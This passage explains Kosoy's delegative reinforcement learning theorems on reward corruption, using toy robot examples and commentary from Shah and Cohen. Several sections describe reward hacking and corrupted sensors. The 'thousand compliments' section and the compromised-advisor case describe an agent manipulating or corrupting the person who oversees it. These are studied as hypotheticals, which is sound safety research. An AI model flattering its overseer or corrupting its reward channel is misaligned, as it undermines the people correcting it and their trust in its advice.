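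1. The advisor never risks corruption. If σ(a | h) > 0, every state that can follow action a is in U.
2. The advisor never loses long-run value. If σ(a | h) > 0, then a is in A⁰(S(h)).
3. The advisor takes a near-optimal action often enough. Some a in A¹(S(h)) has σ(a | h) > ε.
4. The agent can do well without corruption. Some a in A²(S(h)) leads to a state in U with probability 1.

After a history that ends in a corrupt state, the advisor may do anything at all.

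Two hypotheses j and k must also assign the same reward, r_j(h) = r_k(h), to any history h that ends in an uncorrupt state under both. The agent can therefore rely on the reward it observes in uncorrupt states.

Corollary 2 of the post states that for any finite list of such hypotheses, some agent has regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) in true reward, whichever hypothesis is true. This is the same rate as without corruption. For countably infinite lists, Corollary 3 states that regret still goes to 0, but it gives no rate.

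The post lets the advisor's choice depend on the whole history, so a hypothesis can describe an advisor who learns while advising. In this respect it is more general than Kosoy's 2019 paper, where the choice depends only on the current state. But the choice of the post's advisor can't depend on who chose the earlier actions, so the model excludes an advisor who becomes more careful after the agent's mistakes than after their own.

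### A kitchen and a shower

Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, where baking earns 0.8 per round, and can walk freely between there and the shower. The sensor reads 1 in the shower. The robot has two equally likely hypotheses.

Under the short-circuit hypothesis, the shower has a true reward of 0 and is corrupt, and the advisor always stays in the kitchen. Under the good-shower hypothesis, the shower has a true reward of 1 and nothing is corrupt. The advisor then walks from the kitchen to the shower one time in five, and stays in the shower once there. The advisor is locally sane under both hypotheses for ε = 0.1. The hypotheses agree on every reward in the kitchen. They are allowed to disagree about the shower because it is corrupt under one of them.

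The designers now rewrite the short-circuit hypothesis so that the shower becomes a zero-reward state with no exit. The robot discards any hypothesis whose probability is below 1 percent. When it draws the good-shower hypothesis, it plans to go to the shower, but it delegates because the advisor would never go there under the short-circuit hypothesis.

If the short circuit is real, the advisor keeps baking, and the odds of the good-shower hypothesis fall by a fifth each time. After 21 delegations, the robot discards that hypothesis and bakes from then on. It has never seen the false reading and has lost nothing, because the advisor earned 0.8 in every delegated round.

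If the shower really is good, the advisor enters it after five delegations on average. The robot then rules out the short circuit and stays in the shower. There is a 0.9 percent chance that the advisor bakes 21 times in a row, in which case the robot settles for a reward of 0.8 per round.

### Why the rewritten hypotheses work

The proof compares the real environment with an altered one, in which the zero-reward state has replaced all corrupt states.

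The first step is to show that the best achievable value is almost the same in the real and altered environments. In every uncorrupt state, some action in A² is certain to avoid corruption. A policy that always takes such actions never encounters a corrupt state, so it earns the same in both environments. It also earns almost as much as the best policy in the real environment. In the example, the best value is 0.8 with both the real short circuit and its altered version.

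Next, Kosoy shows that the advisor in the altered environment is sane in the ordinary sense, not just locally sane. From an uncorrupt state, the advisor only takes actions that lead to other uncorrupt states, and the alteration does not change the value of these actions enough to matter. In the zero-reward state, all actions have zero value, so no choice there can violate the definition of sanity. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about how a corrupted advisor behaves.

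The ordinary theorem for sane advisors therefore applies, and the agent's regret in the altered environment is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4).

It remains to return to the real environment. Until something becomes corrupt, the agent has the same experiences in both environments and acts the same way. Afterward, it gets 0 per round in the altered environment and at least 0 in the real one, because no true reward is negative. The agent's real total is therefore at least as high as its altered total. Together, these steps give

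best real value − agent's real value ≤ best altered value − agent's altered value + O(1 − γ).

The right-hand side is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4). With a horizon of 100 million rounds, (1 − γ)^(1/4) is 0.01, while 1 − γ is a million times smaller, so the correction for the alteration hardly matters.

The last step is also why the replacement state has a reward of 0. If its reward were 0.5, a real shower with a true reward of 0 would be worse than the altered one, and good performance in the altered house would not guarantee good performance in the real one.

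### What the conditions are for

If the starting state were corrupt, the altered agent would begin in the zero-reward state. Every policy would be equally good there, so the theorem would imply nothing about the real agent. The designers therefore need at least one state where they can trust both the sensor and the advisor, and they must start the agent there.

The condition that the advisor never risks corruption protects the agent. As long as the true hypothesis is on its list, the agent only takes actions that the advisor might take, and these lead from uncorrupt states to other uncorrupt states. But a single exception can defeat this protection. Suppose the advisor steps into the short-circuited shower for one round to clean it. The short-circuit hypothesis, which is true, assigned this probability 0, so the robot rules it out at once. The robot then stands in the shower forever and loses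 0.8 per round. The designers could add a hypothesis under which the advisor sometimes cleans a corrupt shower, but that advisor isn't locally sane, so the theorem would not apply.

The condition also rules out cases where corruption can happen by chance. If lightning has a one-in-a-billion chance of scrambling the sensor each round, regardless of what anyone does, no advisor can be locally sane. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is more lenient because it tolerates a small probability of corruption.

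Requiring a good action that stays uncorrupt rules out environments where the robot does better by risking corruption. For example, downloading the recipe raises the robot's reward but might let an intruder take over the advice channel. If the robot can ignore the intruder and keep baking, then only the download preserves long-run value. The advisor would have to download the file to preserve that value and refuse to download it to avoid the risk of corruption, so no advisor for this task is locally sane.

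This action must be in A², not just A¹, because the losses from small delays add up. Delaying one reward by one round loses about (1 − γ)². If avoiding corruption required such a delay in every round, the total loss over the horizon would be about 1 − γ, or one full round of reward. The alteration would then change V¹, and V¹ determines which actions count as near-optimal for the advisor.

Finally, the agent could not learn its task if the hypotheses disagreed about uncorrupt rewards. Suppose the sensor reads 0.9 for vacuuming and 0.8 for baking. Under one hypothesis both readings are correct, and under another the true reward for vacuuming is 0.1. Neither hypothesis includes any corruption. An advisor who switches between the two chores at random is sane under both, so the robot could not learn which chore to prefer from either the readings or the advice.

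The theorem requires the designers to list the possible forms of corruption, and this list grows quickly. If they suspect ten places, any of which could be corrupt independently of the others, they need 2^10, or 1,024, hypotheses. By the bound in Kosoy's 2019 paper, going from 2 hypotheses to 1,024 requires a horizon roughly 2 × 10^17 times as long for the same guarantee. The bound is very pessimistic in this case. If an advisor visits each place one time in five when it is good and never when it is corrupt, a few hundred delegations are enough to determine which of the ten are corrupt.

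### After the agent has entered a corrupt state

As with traps, the agent can enter a corrupt state only after it has discarded the true hypothesis. If the short circuit in the kitchen example is real, the agent can't discard the true hypothesis, because every choice the advisor makes is evidence for it.

An agent that enters a corrupt state is unlikely to notice. In the altered environment, the agent receives a special observation in the zero-reward state, but in the real environment it does not. If the robot steps into a short-circuited shower, it sees tiles and a reading of 1. Any remaining hypothesis under which the shower is corrupt predicted the special observation instead, so Bayes' rule reduces the probability of these hypotheses to 0. As soon as the robot enters, it becomes certain that the shower is not corrupt and has no reason to leave.

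The theorem still holds, because its proof assumes that the agent gets nothing after corruption. But the designers of a real robot would want it to walk out of the shower. The agent in Kosoy's first post might detect the corruption and continue without its advisor, but this robot can't, because the rewriting erased everything it knew about what corrupt states look like.

### When the observations are false

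In the shower example, the reward is false, but the robot knows which state it is in. The agent always knows its state in the models of Everitt and colleagues and of Kosoy's 2019 paper, so neither model covers false observations.

The October post allows for corrupted states, because the agent never observes its state directly. It has only its history, and each hypothesis has its own function S for converting that history into a state. Two hypotheses can therefore assign different states to the same history.

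In the tomato garden example, the agent has walked into a certain cell, and now all the plants look watered. Under the sprinkler hypothesis, S(h) is a state in which water is running and every plant is wet. This state is uncorrupt and has the maximum reward. Under the bucket hypothesis, the same history leads to a corrupt state in which the agent has a bucket over its head and the plants are drying out. The two hypotheses may assign different rewards to this history because it ends in an uncorrupt state under only one of them.

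An agent with both hypotheses delegates before it enters the cell. An advisor who can see the garden steps into the cell with probability above ε if the cell contains a sprinkler switch, but never if it contains a bucket. The advisor doesn't have to rely on the agent's camera. Each hypothesis assigns a state to every history, so it can describe an advisor who responds to the actual state of the garden.

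Kosoy's definition only requires the rewards and the advisor to be reliable in uncorrupt states. Observations in these states can be inaccurate, as long as the agent's hypotheses account for the errors. For example, a camera that shows every room mirrored does no harm if the true hypothesis includes the mirroring.

However, the history has to determine the state under each hypothesis. This is awkward even in the garden, where the tomatoes dry out at random. With a bucket over its head, the agent can't see which plants have dried out, so the history doesn't determine this. The states in the bucket hypothesis have to depend on something the history does determine, such as the number of rounds under the bucket, and each state's reward is the expected reward given that number. The count also has to stop at some point, because the number of states must be finite. A camera that freezes at random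 without any sign is harder to describe this way, since the agent's uncertainty about its position can take many more forms.

### Is it enough to stay away?

In the comments on the Alignment Newsletter, Shah objected that the guarantee wouldn't be much progress if it required the advisor never to explore anywhere that reward hacking could occur. Kosoy confirmed that the algorithm deals with corruption by never letting the agent go there, and asked why this was bad and whether an agent should explore a state in which something has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards. Shah agreed that it should not.

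The theorem also requires less than Shah's wording suggests. The advisor has to avoid states where something is already corrupt, but it can enter states from which the agent could corrupt something. Suppose a robot works at the computer that stores its reward program. The robot is in an uncorrupt state until it changes the program. If the advisor also works at this computer, the robot can work there without asking. It delegates only when it is about to make a change that, under one of the robot's hypotheses, the advisor would never make. The forbidden region may therefore be quite small, but the robot needs a hypothesis that marks the harmful change as corrupting.

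Kosoy suspected that Shah was objecting to the sharp line between corrupt and uncorrupt states, because in reality corruption comes in degrees and an advisor avoids most of it but not all. Kosoy conceded that the model is extremely simplified in this respect but still considered it progress. Shah replied that this was closer to the objection but not quite it, and gave the example of an agent that has learned to maximize the number of paperclips and has built a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realize that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips.

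Kosoy answered that a suitable advisor would not do anything complicated that they did not understand, so the agent could not do it either. This is consistent with the definition, since an advisor who might switch on the nanorobot is not locally sane. But this requires the advisor to recognize the limits of their own understanding every time. It also limits the agent to plans the advisor can follow, even when another plan would be harmless and much better.

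### Does the guarantee cover traps?

Michael Cohen raised a more technical objection in the comments on *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*. One step of the proof assumes the agent can reach every state from the start, and discards any state it cannot reach. Cohen pointed out that this might leave only one state, and concluded that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments. In an ergodic environment, the agent can always get back to any state it has left, so there are no traps. If Cohen were right, the theorem would not cover environments with traps, which are its main purpose.

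The proof does not support this reading, because it requires a path from the start to every state but not a path back. In Kosoy's two-state example, action *b* leads from the start into the trap, and no action leads out. The proof still keeps both states because the agent can reach both. If no action could move the agent away from the start, only one state would remain, and the agent would have nothing to learn.

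Kosoy discards unreachable states because the definition of a locally sane advisor applies only after histories that can occur. The comparison between the real and altered environments needs every uncorrupt state to have a good action that avoids corruption, and an unreachable state, such as a cellar that no action can open, might lack one. Removing the cellar from the model doesn't change the agent's rewards, because the agent can never get in.

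The corruption result depends on the ordinary theorem allowing traps, because the zero-reward state that replaces the corrupt states is a trap. Without traps, the condition that the advisor never loses long-run value would be pointless, because the agent could recover from any mistake and every action would have the same long-run value.

Cohen also put two question marks after Kosoy's remark that standard regret bounds apply only to episodic learning, in which the agent regularly gets a fresh start. The criticism is justified, because standard bounds also exist for a single unbroken run, provided the environment has no traps. Everitt and colleagues use such a bound in their proof about cross-checking. Kosoy's 2019 paper describes both approaches correctly.

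### An advisor who can already avoid every catastrophe

Kosoy calls the requirements for a locally sane advisor "still unrealistic for humans in the real world". Shah made the same criticism of the 2019 paper's assumptions in the Alignment Newsletter, but saw them as a starting point that Kosoy planned to make more realistic to find out which ones are really necessary.

Kosoy thinks the most serious problem is that the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe, including those that nobody in the house has caused. Suppose gas is leaking into the house, and until somebody closes a valve, each round has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that ends all reward. Each round of delay loses 0.1 percent of the long-run value. A locally sane advisor never loses any, so they have to take the safest route to the valve from the first round. An advisor who stops to read the manual or doesn't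 know where the valve is fails the definition.

The theorem doesn't apply if the advisor is slow to find the valve, even if the robot could find it much faster. An advisor who is fast enough can prevent the explosion without the robot. Kosoy therefore considers the October result unsuitable for modeling AI systems that prevent catastrophes, the application that interests Kosoy most. The later results on mitigating catastrophes relax the requirement on the advisor's speed. The faulty shower fits the October theorem because nothing gets worse while the advisor stays in the kitchen.

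## Why the impossibility proof fails once there is an advisor, and when it returns

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent on its own cannot tell corrupted rewards from true ones. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* proves that an agent with a suitable advisor can still get nearly all the true reward. The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions, and an invented example with three states shows which differences matter.

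### A hallway and two rooms

A robot starts in a hallway where it earns a reward of 0.2 per round, and its sensor correctly reads 0.2. Each round, it can stay in the hallway or enter room A or room B, but either door locks permanently behind it. The sensor reads 1 in both rooms, and only one of these readings is correct. Under hypothesis H1, the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. Under H2, it is 1 in A and 0 in B.

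A robot that knew which room was good would enter it at once and earn 1,000 over 1,000 rounds. Without help, the robot can't find out, because under both hypotheses it reads 0.2 in the hallway and 1 in whichever room it enters. Compared with the robot that knew, one that always enters A loses 1,000 under H1 and nothing under H2. One that stays in the hallway loses 800 under both, and one that picks a room by flipping a coin loses 500 on average under both. No strategy has a better worst case, because each round in a room loses a full point under one of the hypotheses and each round in the hallway loses 0.8 under both, so the losses under the two hypotheses add up to at least 1,000.

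Now suppose the robot has an advisor who stays in the hallway with probability 0.9 and otherwise enters the good room. Under Kosoy's rule, the robot delegates if the advisor would never take the robot's intended action under at least one hypothesis the robot still considers. When the robot follows H1, it intends to enter B, which the advisor would never do under H2, and when it follows H2, it intends to enter A, which the advisor would never do under H1. It therefore delegates until the advisor moves, which takes 10 rounds on average. It spends an average of nine of those rounds in the hallway, earning 0.8 less in each than it could have, so its expected loss is 7.2.

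This loss does not grow with time, whereas flipping a coin adds another 0.5 to the loss every round. The coin is better only if the robot runs for eight rounds or fewer. The robot also has no risk of discarding the true hypothesis, a risk that accounted for nearly all the regret in the boiler example. The advisor is equally likely to wait under H1 and H2, so waiting never shifts the odds between them.

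The robot does no better here than the advisor, who would also have lost 7.2 acting alone. The robot becomes useful when what it learned applies again. For example, a second robot that starts with the first one's record can enter the right room immediately.

### Does this advisor qualify?

The hallway is uncorrupt under both hypotheses, so the robot starts in a state where it can trust the sensor and the advisor. The room with the false reading, A under H1 and B under H2, is corrupt. Because the two hypotheses are symmetric, checking the conditions for a locally sane advisor under H1 is enough.

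From the hallway, the advisor either waits or enters B, and neither leads to a corrupt state. Neither loses long-run value, since a robot that waits can still enter B later. The advisor must also take a near-optimal action with probability above ε. Entering B counts, but waiting doesn't because it wastes a round. The advisor enters B with probability 0.1, so the condition holds for any ε below 0.1. The robot must also be able to do well without risking corruption, which it can do by entering B. Once the robot is in B, no action has any effect, so all the conditions hold there too.

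The two hypotheses must also agree on the reward in any state that is uncorrupt under both. The hallway is the only such state, and its reward is 0.2 under both H1 and H2.

The guarantee therefore applies, but it is much weaker than the direct calculation. For a horizon of 1,000 rounds, the bound in Kosoy's 2019 paper is about 1, the maximum on its scale, even before multiplying by a constant that the paper leaves unspecified. So only the direct calculation shows that the robot does well at this horizon.

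### Why a mirror image no longer works

The impossibility proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the readings stay the same. In the mirror image of H1, A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and the hallway is worth 0.8. The hallway sensor still reads 0.2, so the robot starts in a corrupt state, which violates Kosoy's conditions. Calling the hallway uncorrupt would not help, because H1 and its mirror image would then assign it different rewards.

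One trustworthy state is not enough to make the proof fail. H2 is the same mirror image with the hallway's value set back to 0.2, and an unaided robot still can't do better than a coin flip. If the hallway were worth 0.5, the conditions would allow even the full mirror image, since 1 − 0.5 is 0.5. Everitt and colleagues also gave their Bayesian agents certified states, and both agents still had the largest possible regret.

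The proof fails because the advisor acts differently under H1 and H2, as the definition of a locally sane advisor requires. Suppose two hypotheses predict the same observations, and the advisor is locally sane and behaves identically under both. Then some policy is near-optimal under the first hypothesis and uses only actions the advisor might take, because the advisor takes a near-optimal action with some probability in every uncorrupt state.

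The advisor's possible actions never lead from an uncorrupt state to a corrupt one under either hypothesis. Every state the policy visits is therefore uncorrupt under both hypotheses, so the rewards there must be the same, and the policy earns the same total under both. The same argument works with the hypotheses exchanged, so the best achievable totals are almost equal, and the policy is near-optimal under both.

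The impossibility proof needs a pair of environments that look alike but require opposite behavior. If a locally sane advisor behaves the same way under two hypotheses, one policy is good enough for both, so the agent doesn't have to tell them apart. If the hypotheses require different policies, the advisor must behave differently under each, and the agent can observe this by delegating.

The argument assumes that the advisor never leads the agent into a corrupt state and sometimes takes a near-optimal action. If either assumption fails, the impossibility can return.

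### An advisor who is already compromised

Under a third hypothesis, H3, the true rewards are the same as under H1, so A is bad and B is good. But somebody has already bribed or deceived the advisor, who now waits with probability 0.9 and otherwise enters A.

The robot can't distinguish H3 from H2. Under both, the advisor waits for a while and then enters A, where the sensor reads 1. Since the true rewards under H3 and H2 are opposite, the robot's losses under the two again add up to at least 1,000, and the best worst-case loss is again 500. A robot that trusts its advisor does much worse if H3 is true, losing an average of 7.2 in the hallway and about 991 in room A, or 998.2 in total.

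Kosoy's conditions rule out H3. If the hallway counts as corrupt because the advisor is unreliable there, the robot starts in a corrupt state. If the hallway counts as uncorrupt, the advisor sometimes walks from there into a corrupt room and gives up all long-run value.

The impossibility returns when the designers allow every possible advisor as well as every possible reward and corruption function. Each environment then has a mirror image with the same advisor, and delegating has the same visible effects in both. The proof by Everitt and colleagues applies unchanged, with delegation treated as another action.

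Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't uniquely separate a person's behavior into a goal and a method of pursuing it. An advisor who enters A may want what is in A and act sensibly, or may want what is in B and act against that wish. Watching the advisor in enough different environments would resolve many other ambiguities about the advisor's goals, but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer also needs assumptions about how people's actions relate to their goals, and that these can't come from observation alone. Kosoy's definition of a locally sane advisor is one such assumption.

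A similar exchange preceded the 2017 impossibility paper. *CIRL Wireheading*, a forum post, presented an early version of the kitchen-and-bathroom example, in which the robot misreads what a person does in one of the two states. A commenter thought a person who acts against their own preferences would make a better example than a misreading. The reply was that a person under the influence of drugs or propaganda could indeed be modeled in much the same way. The post used a sensor error because that example works even if the human is perfectly rational.

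### An advisor who never moves

An advisor can also make the problem unsolvable without doing anything wrong. Suppose the advisor always stays in the hallway, whichever room is good, perhaps because they are cautious and don't know what is behind the doors. They never risk corruption or lose long-run value, so they meet both conditions that forbid harm. But they never take a near-optimal action, because every round in the hallway is wasted.

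The advisor's behavior is now the same under both hypotheses, so the robot again cannot tell which is true. Over 1,000 rounds, it loses 800 if it always delegates and 500 if it stops delegating and flips a coin.

This table gives the average losses over 1,000 rounds. H4 and H5 have the same true rewards as H1 and H2, but with the advisor who never moves.

| Hypothesis | Good room | Advisor enters | Loss if the robot always delegates | Loss with a coin flip |
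|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | B | B | 7.2 | 500 |
| H2 | A | A | 7.2 | 500 |
| H3 | B | A | 998.2 | 500 |
| H4 | B | neither | 800 | 500 |
| H5 | A | neither | 800 | 500 |

The loss changes gradually between the useful advisor and the one who never moves. With an advisor who enters the good room once in 1,000 rounds on average, the robot loses about 505 over 1,000 rounds, slightly more than with the coin. Over a million rounds, it loses about 800 with this advisor and 500,000 with the coin. An advisor who rarely helps is therefore good enough over a long horizon, as long as the probability of help doesn't shrink as the horizon grows.

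With a compromised advisor, by contrast, more time only makes the loss larger. The locked doors add to the problem because the advisor's choice takes effect as soon as the robot delegates, so the robot is already in room A when it first sees what the advisor prefers.

The comments on *CIRL Wireheading* are also relevant to the advisor who never moves. In the post's example, the robot could enter the corrupt state through an action that the human didn't have, and a commenter asked what would happen if both had the same actions. The reply was that this difference isn't essential, since a random event could put the robot in that state instead. An advisor has the same actions as the robot, but an advisor who never takes the informative ones reveals as little as the person in the kitchen did.

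### Why it may help to move the assumption

An agent that delegates still has to make an assumption it cannot check, but the assumption is about the advisor instead of the reward. An unaided robot must assume something about the sensor, for example that it works in room A, while a robot with an advisor must assume that the advisor isn't compromised and will sometimes do the right thing.

This can still be a gain, mainly because of where the assumption has to hold. Nobody can test the sensor in room A without locking something into room A. The advisor has to be sound in the hallway, before the robot has done anything, and the designers can investigate that in advance. They can check who is at the other end of the advice channel, or ask other people. Suppose they ask three people which room to enter. If at most one is compromised and the others know the answer, a majority vote identifies the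 good room. Everitt and colleagues use the same vote for cross-checking, with q = 1. It works only if all three people answer before anyone opens a door.

The assumption is also modest in one respect, since it is enough for the advisor to enter the good room one time in ten, provided it never enters the bad one. And as Kosoy notes in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an advisor passes on what people know without anyone writing it out as a detailed prior. But the advisor can't pass on which room is good if nobody knows.

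Under the Hippocratic principle, which Kosoy proposed in 2021 and Steven Byrnes describes in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an AI system should not make things worse, in expectation according to the user's beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Under H3, the compromised advisor would have entered room A without any robot, so a robot that always delegates loses exactly as much as the advisor would have. An unaided robot that happens to prefer room A loses 1,000 under H1, where a sound advisor alone would have lost 7.2. Delegation thus tends to preserve the failures people would have had anyway, while trusting the sensor adds new ones. This comparison is fair only if the robot had no part in compromising its advisor.

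### Does the agent need the right hypotheses to begin with?

In the example, the robot already knows that exactly one room is good and how the advisor behaves in each case. A real agent would need a source for such hypotheses. Shah considered finding one the main difficulty, whereas Kosoy thought any sufficiently capable agent needs a rich set of hypotheses anyway.

If the true hypothesis is not among those the robot considers, the robot can fail without ever noticing. Suppose the advisor never moves, but the robot considers only H1 and H2. After 1,000 rounds of delegating and waiting, it has seen an outcome with a probability of less than 1 in 10^45 under either hypothesis. A person would have concluded long ago that both were wrong. But the outcome was equally probable under both, so the robot still considers them equally likely and keeps waiting.

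Kosoy's answer to Shah is fairly convincing on missing hypotheses. An agent that can't predict what happens in a house won't be much good at baking either, so its builders have to solve most of this problem even if they don't care about safety. Kosoy also doesn't think the hypotheses have to be an explicit list. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing average regret under some natural prior. Kosoy thinks this is also true of deep learning systems, although nobody yet knows how to describe their prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

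Byrnes points out that no agent can have a hypothesis that is completely true, because the real world includes the computer the agent runs on. One response is infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alex Appel in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so a hypothesis can predict some things and leave others open. In Kosoy's example, the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit in an endless sequence is 0, and the even-numbered bits can be anything. Similarly, a robot's hypothesis might cover which rooms its advisor avoids but not the plumbing. The theorem in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* doesn't cover such incomplete hypotheses.

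But the guarantee also requires the agent to leave out some hypotheses, and Kosoy's answer does not help with this. The advisor must be locally sane under every hypothesis on the agent's list, so the list must exclude H3. A rich prior designed for capability would probably include H3, since H3 predicts the same observations as H2. An agent can become arbitrarily good at predicting its observations without ever finding evidence against H3.

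Kosoy expects a good prior to favor simpler hypotheses, but this may not be enough to dismiss H3, even though H3 needs an extra explanation of how the advisor was compromised. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even with a reasonable preference for simplicity, an observer can't distinguish the true account of a person's goals from others that would lead to high regret.

The designers therefore have to exclude H3 themselves. They can do so with one rule that removes every hypothesis under which the advisor is not locally sane. If the hypotheses are listed explicitly, a program could apply this rule, because each hypothesis specifies the true rewards and the advisor's behavior. It is much less clear how to apply it to a neural network whose hypotheses nobody can read. Excluding H3 also doesn't make it less likely to be true.

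Plaut and colleagues do not use a list of hypotheses about the environment, but their approach still has this problem. Under H3, their agent would follow its mentor into room A and earn nothing there, yet by their measure it would have no regret.

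## Partial corruption and manipulation of the advisor

In the hallway example, the advisor is either sound or thoroughly compromised. Most real influence is weaker than a bribe. Suppose the household robot compliments its owner while it works, and the owner slowly becomes less strict about unwashed floors. The owner's advice is still worth something, but it now understates what a shortcut costs. Kosoy's October theorem cannot describe such an owner, because it treats every state as either corrupt or uncorrupt. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, which revises the earlier theorem about an advisor who alone knows the goal, can. (DIRL is short for delegative inverse reinforcement learning.)

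### Reading losses off the advisor's choices

The original definition of a β-rational advisor starts from the true cost of each action and requires the advisor to take costly actions exponentially less often. The revision starts from what the advisor does. If the advisor's favorite action in some situation is k times as likely as another action, the other action has a loss of

L = ln(k) / β.

The favorite has a loss of 0. With β = 100, an action that the advisor takes a thousandth as often as the favorite has a loss of about 0.07. An action that the advisor never takes has an infinite loss.

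An advisor is β-rational in the new sense if, along any course of action, the discounted sum of these losses is at least the regret of that course, apart from a shortfall that vanishes as the horizon grows. The true costs along any course of action also add up to its regret, so the two definitions compare the same quantities. The new definition requires the comparison to hold only for the total instead of in every round, so an advisor can be too tolerant at some points and make up for it at others.

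Kosoy no longer needs a pessimistic version of the environment to deal with corruption. If the advisor would never take the step that corrupts the advice channel, that step has an infinite loss, which no later shortfall can outweigh. This holds whatever advice comes through the channel afterward. The theorem is unchanged, and β must still grow faster than t^(2/3).

If an advisor doesn't quite qualify, the proof adds its shortfall to the bound on the agent's regret, averaged over the agent's hypotheses. If the advisor downloads the recipe file that has a 5 percent chance of letting an intruder into the advice channel, a hostile intruder can cause a shortfall of at most 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.04. Lightning that scrambles the channel once in a billion rounds causes a shortfall of about a millionth at a horizon of 1,000 rounds. The definition excludes both cases because neither shortfall vanishes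 as the horizon grows, but a designer with a fixed horizon might accept either.

### Errors that add up

Partial corruption means that the advisor's behavior understates costs by a limited amount. In uncorrupt states, the loss L of every action is at least its true cost. In corrupt states, it may be lower than the true cost by up to δ in each round. Let m be the last round in which the advisor is still sound. Kosoy shows that the advisor qualifies if, for every history that leads into corruption,

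sum over rounds n = 0 to m of γ^n × (L − true cost) ≥ δ × γ^(m+1) / (1 − γ).

The right-hand side is the total of all the errors that can follow, discounted to the start. The left-hand side is the aversion the advisor showed on the way there, over and above what the actions would have cost anyway. (In Kosoy's notation the true cost is V − Q, the value of the best action minus the value of the chosen one. The post prints L − V − Q, which seems to be a slip for L − (V − Q).)

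Suppose the horizon is 1,000 rounds, δ is 0.001, and corruption begins right after the first round. The errors then add up to about 1, which is the whole range of utility. With β = 100, the advisor has to take the corrupting step e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times less often than the favorite action.

An error of 0.001 is large at this horizon because it equals a full round's reward. An owner with an error of that size may be indifferent between a robot that works and one that stands idle, and if the error is repeated in every round, it can hide the loss of all the reward. If δ is a hundred times smaller, the errors add up to only 0.01, and with the same β the owner may take the corrupting step 37 percent as often as the favorite action.

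That leniency disappears at long horizons because β has to grow. With a horizon of 100 million rounds and β at 1 million, an advisor facing the same total error of 0.01 has to be less likely to take the corrupting step by a factor of e^10,000. The revision therefore replaces "never" with "almost never", even for corruption that could reduce the agent's reward by only 1 percent.

The owner must be just as averse to a corrupting step in round 500 as in round 1, because discounting shrinks the errors that follow the step and the aversion to it by the same factor. Corruption stops mattering only when it is many horizons away.

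### A thousand compliments

The advisor can spread the aversion over many steps. Suppose the robot can work silently or with a compliment, and after 1,000 compliments the owner no longer notices whether it works at all. The error is again 0.001 per round. With β = 1,000, a loss of 0.0006 per compliment satisfies Kosoy's condition. An owner who chooses for the robot may then pick the compliment 55 percent as often as silent work.

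If this owner made every decision, the thousandth compliment would come after about 2,800 rounds. A robot that has learned the owner's slight preference for silence leaves out the compliments whenever it acts alone, so it can avoid a slide that the owner would not have avoided. (The theorem's numerical bound is too loose to guarantee this at a horizon of 1,000 rounds.)

But the theorem gives a guarantee only if the owner dislikes the compliments at least a little. An owner who enjoys them shows no aversion before becoming corrupted, so the left-hand side of the condition is 0. This is a serious gap, because flattery tends to work best on people who like it.

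### An advisor who can't prevent every accident

The revised definition is for the setting where the agent sees no rewards. For the setting with rewards, Kosoy's *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) proves a theorem that permits a small chance of entering a corrupt state. Kosoy wrote it for cases like the gas leak.

Kosoy divides the uncorrupt states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe is pending, and safe ones, where somebody has averted it. In a safe state, the advisor must be locally sane as before. In a dangerous state, the environment may bring on the catastrophe with a probability of up to p per round, and the advisor may do something arbitrary with the same probability. The advisor must still take the right action with a probability above ε. The agent's regret is then at most of order

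p × τ^(1/4) × t^(3/4),

where τ is now the average number of rounds the best policy needs to reach safety. This form of the bound applies when a catastrophe would normally strike well within the horizon and the best policy needs far less time than that.

Kosoy's example works like a combination lock. The code has n binary digits, and in each round someone can add a digit, delete one or, once the code is complete, confirm it. Confirming the right code leads to safety, and confirming a wrong one leads to disaster. Each round spent adding or deleting a digit also carries an n^(−5) risk of disaster. The advisor adds and deletes digits at random but recognizes the right code, and confirms a wrong one only with probability n^(−5).

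For n = 30, disaster occurs after about 24 million rounds on average, while the advisor alone would need on the order of a billion rounds to find the code. The agent has a short list of candidate codes and can enter one itself, because the advisor might enter any digits, and then delegate the confirmation. An agent that knew the code would face a risk of about one in 800,000. As n grows, the advisor's chance of disaster approaches 1 and the agent's approaches 0. However, the proven bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4) and is useless for a 30-digit code.

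This is the clearest case in Kosoy's posts of an agent that succeeds where its advisor would almost certainly fail. The advisor only has to recognize a good plan, not find one. Kosoy compares the example to researcher Paul Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents, where a person approves or rejects what an agent is about to do.

The theorem still treats each state as either corrupt or uncorrupt, and it permits the advisor's occasional slips only while a catastrophe is pending. It therefore doesn't cover an owner who steps into the faulty shower once, on an ordinary day, to clean it. Kosoy considers it reasonably realistic that the agent can reach some arrangement of the world that the advisor endorses and can manage without causing lasting harm.

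### Staying close to the advisor

In the comments on the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, Kosoy suggested a softer restriction that would limit how far the agent's policy may depart from the advisor's. A standard measure of this departure is the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the probabilities that two policies give to the same outcome. Suppose the advisor would end up in a corrupt state once in 100,000 days. If no outcome is more than 100 times as likely under the agent's policy as under the advisor's, the agent ends up there at most once in 1,000 days.

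The argument works without a list of the corrupt states. It also covers damage that accumulates slowly, such as a gradual drift in what the owner wants, because any damage that is small on average under the advisor's policy can be at most 100 times as large under the agent's. Quantilization, which chooses at random among options that look good, relies on the same reasoning.

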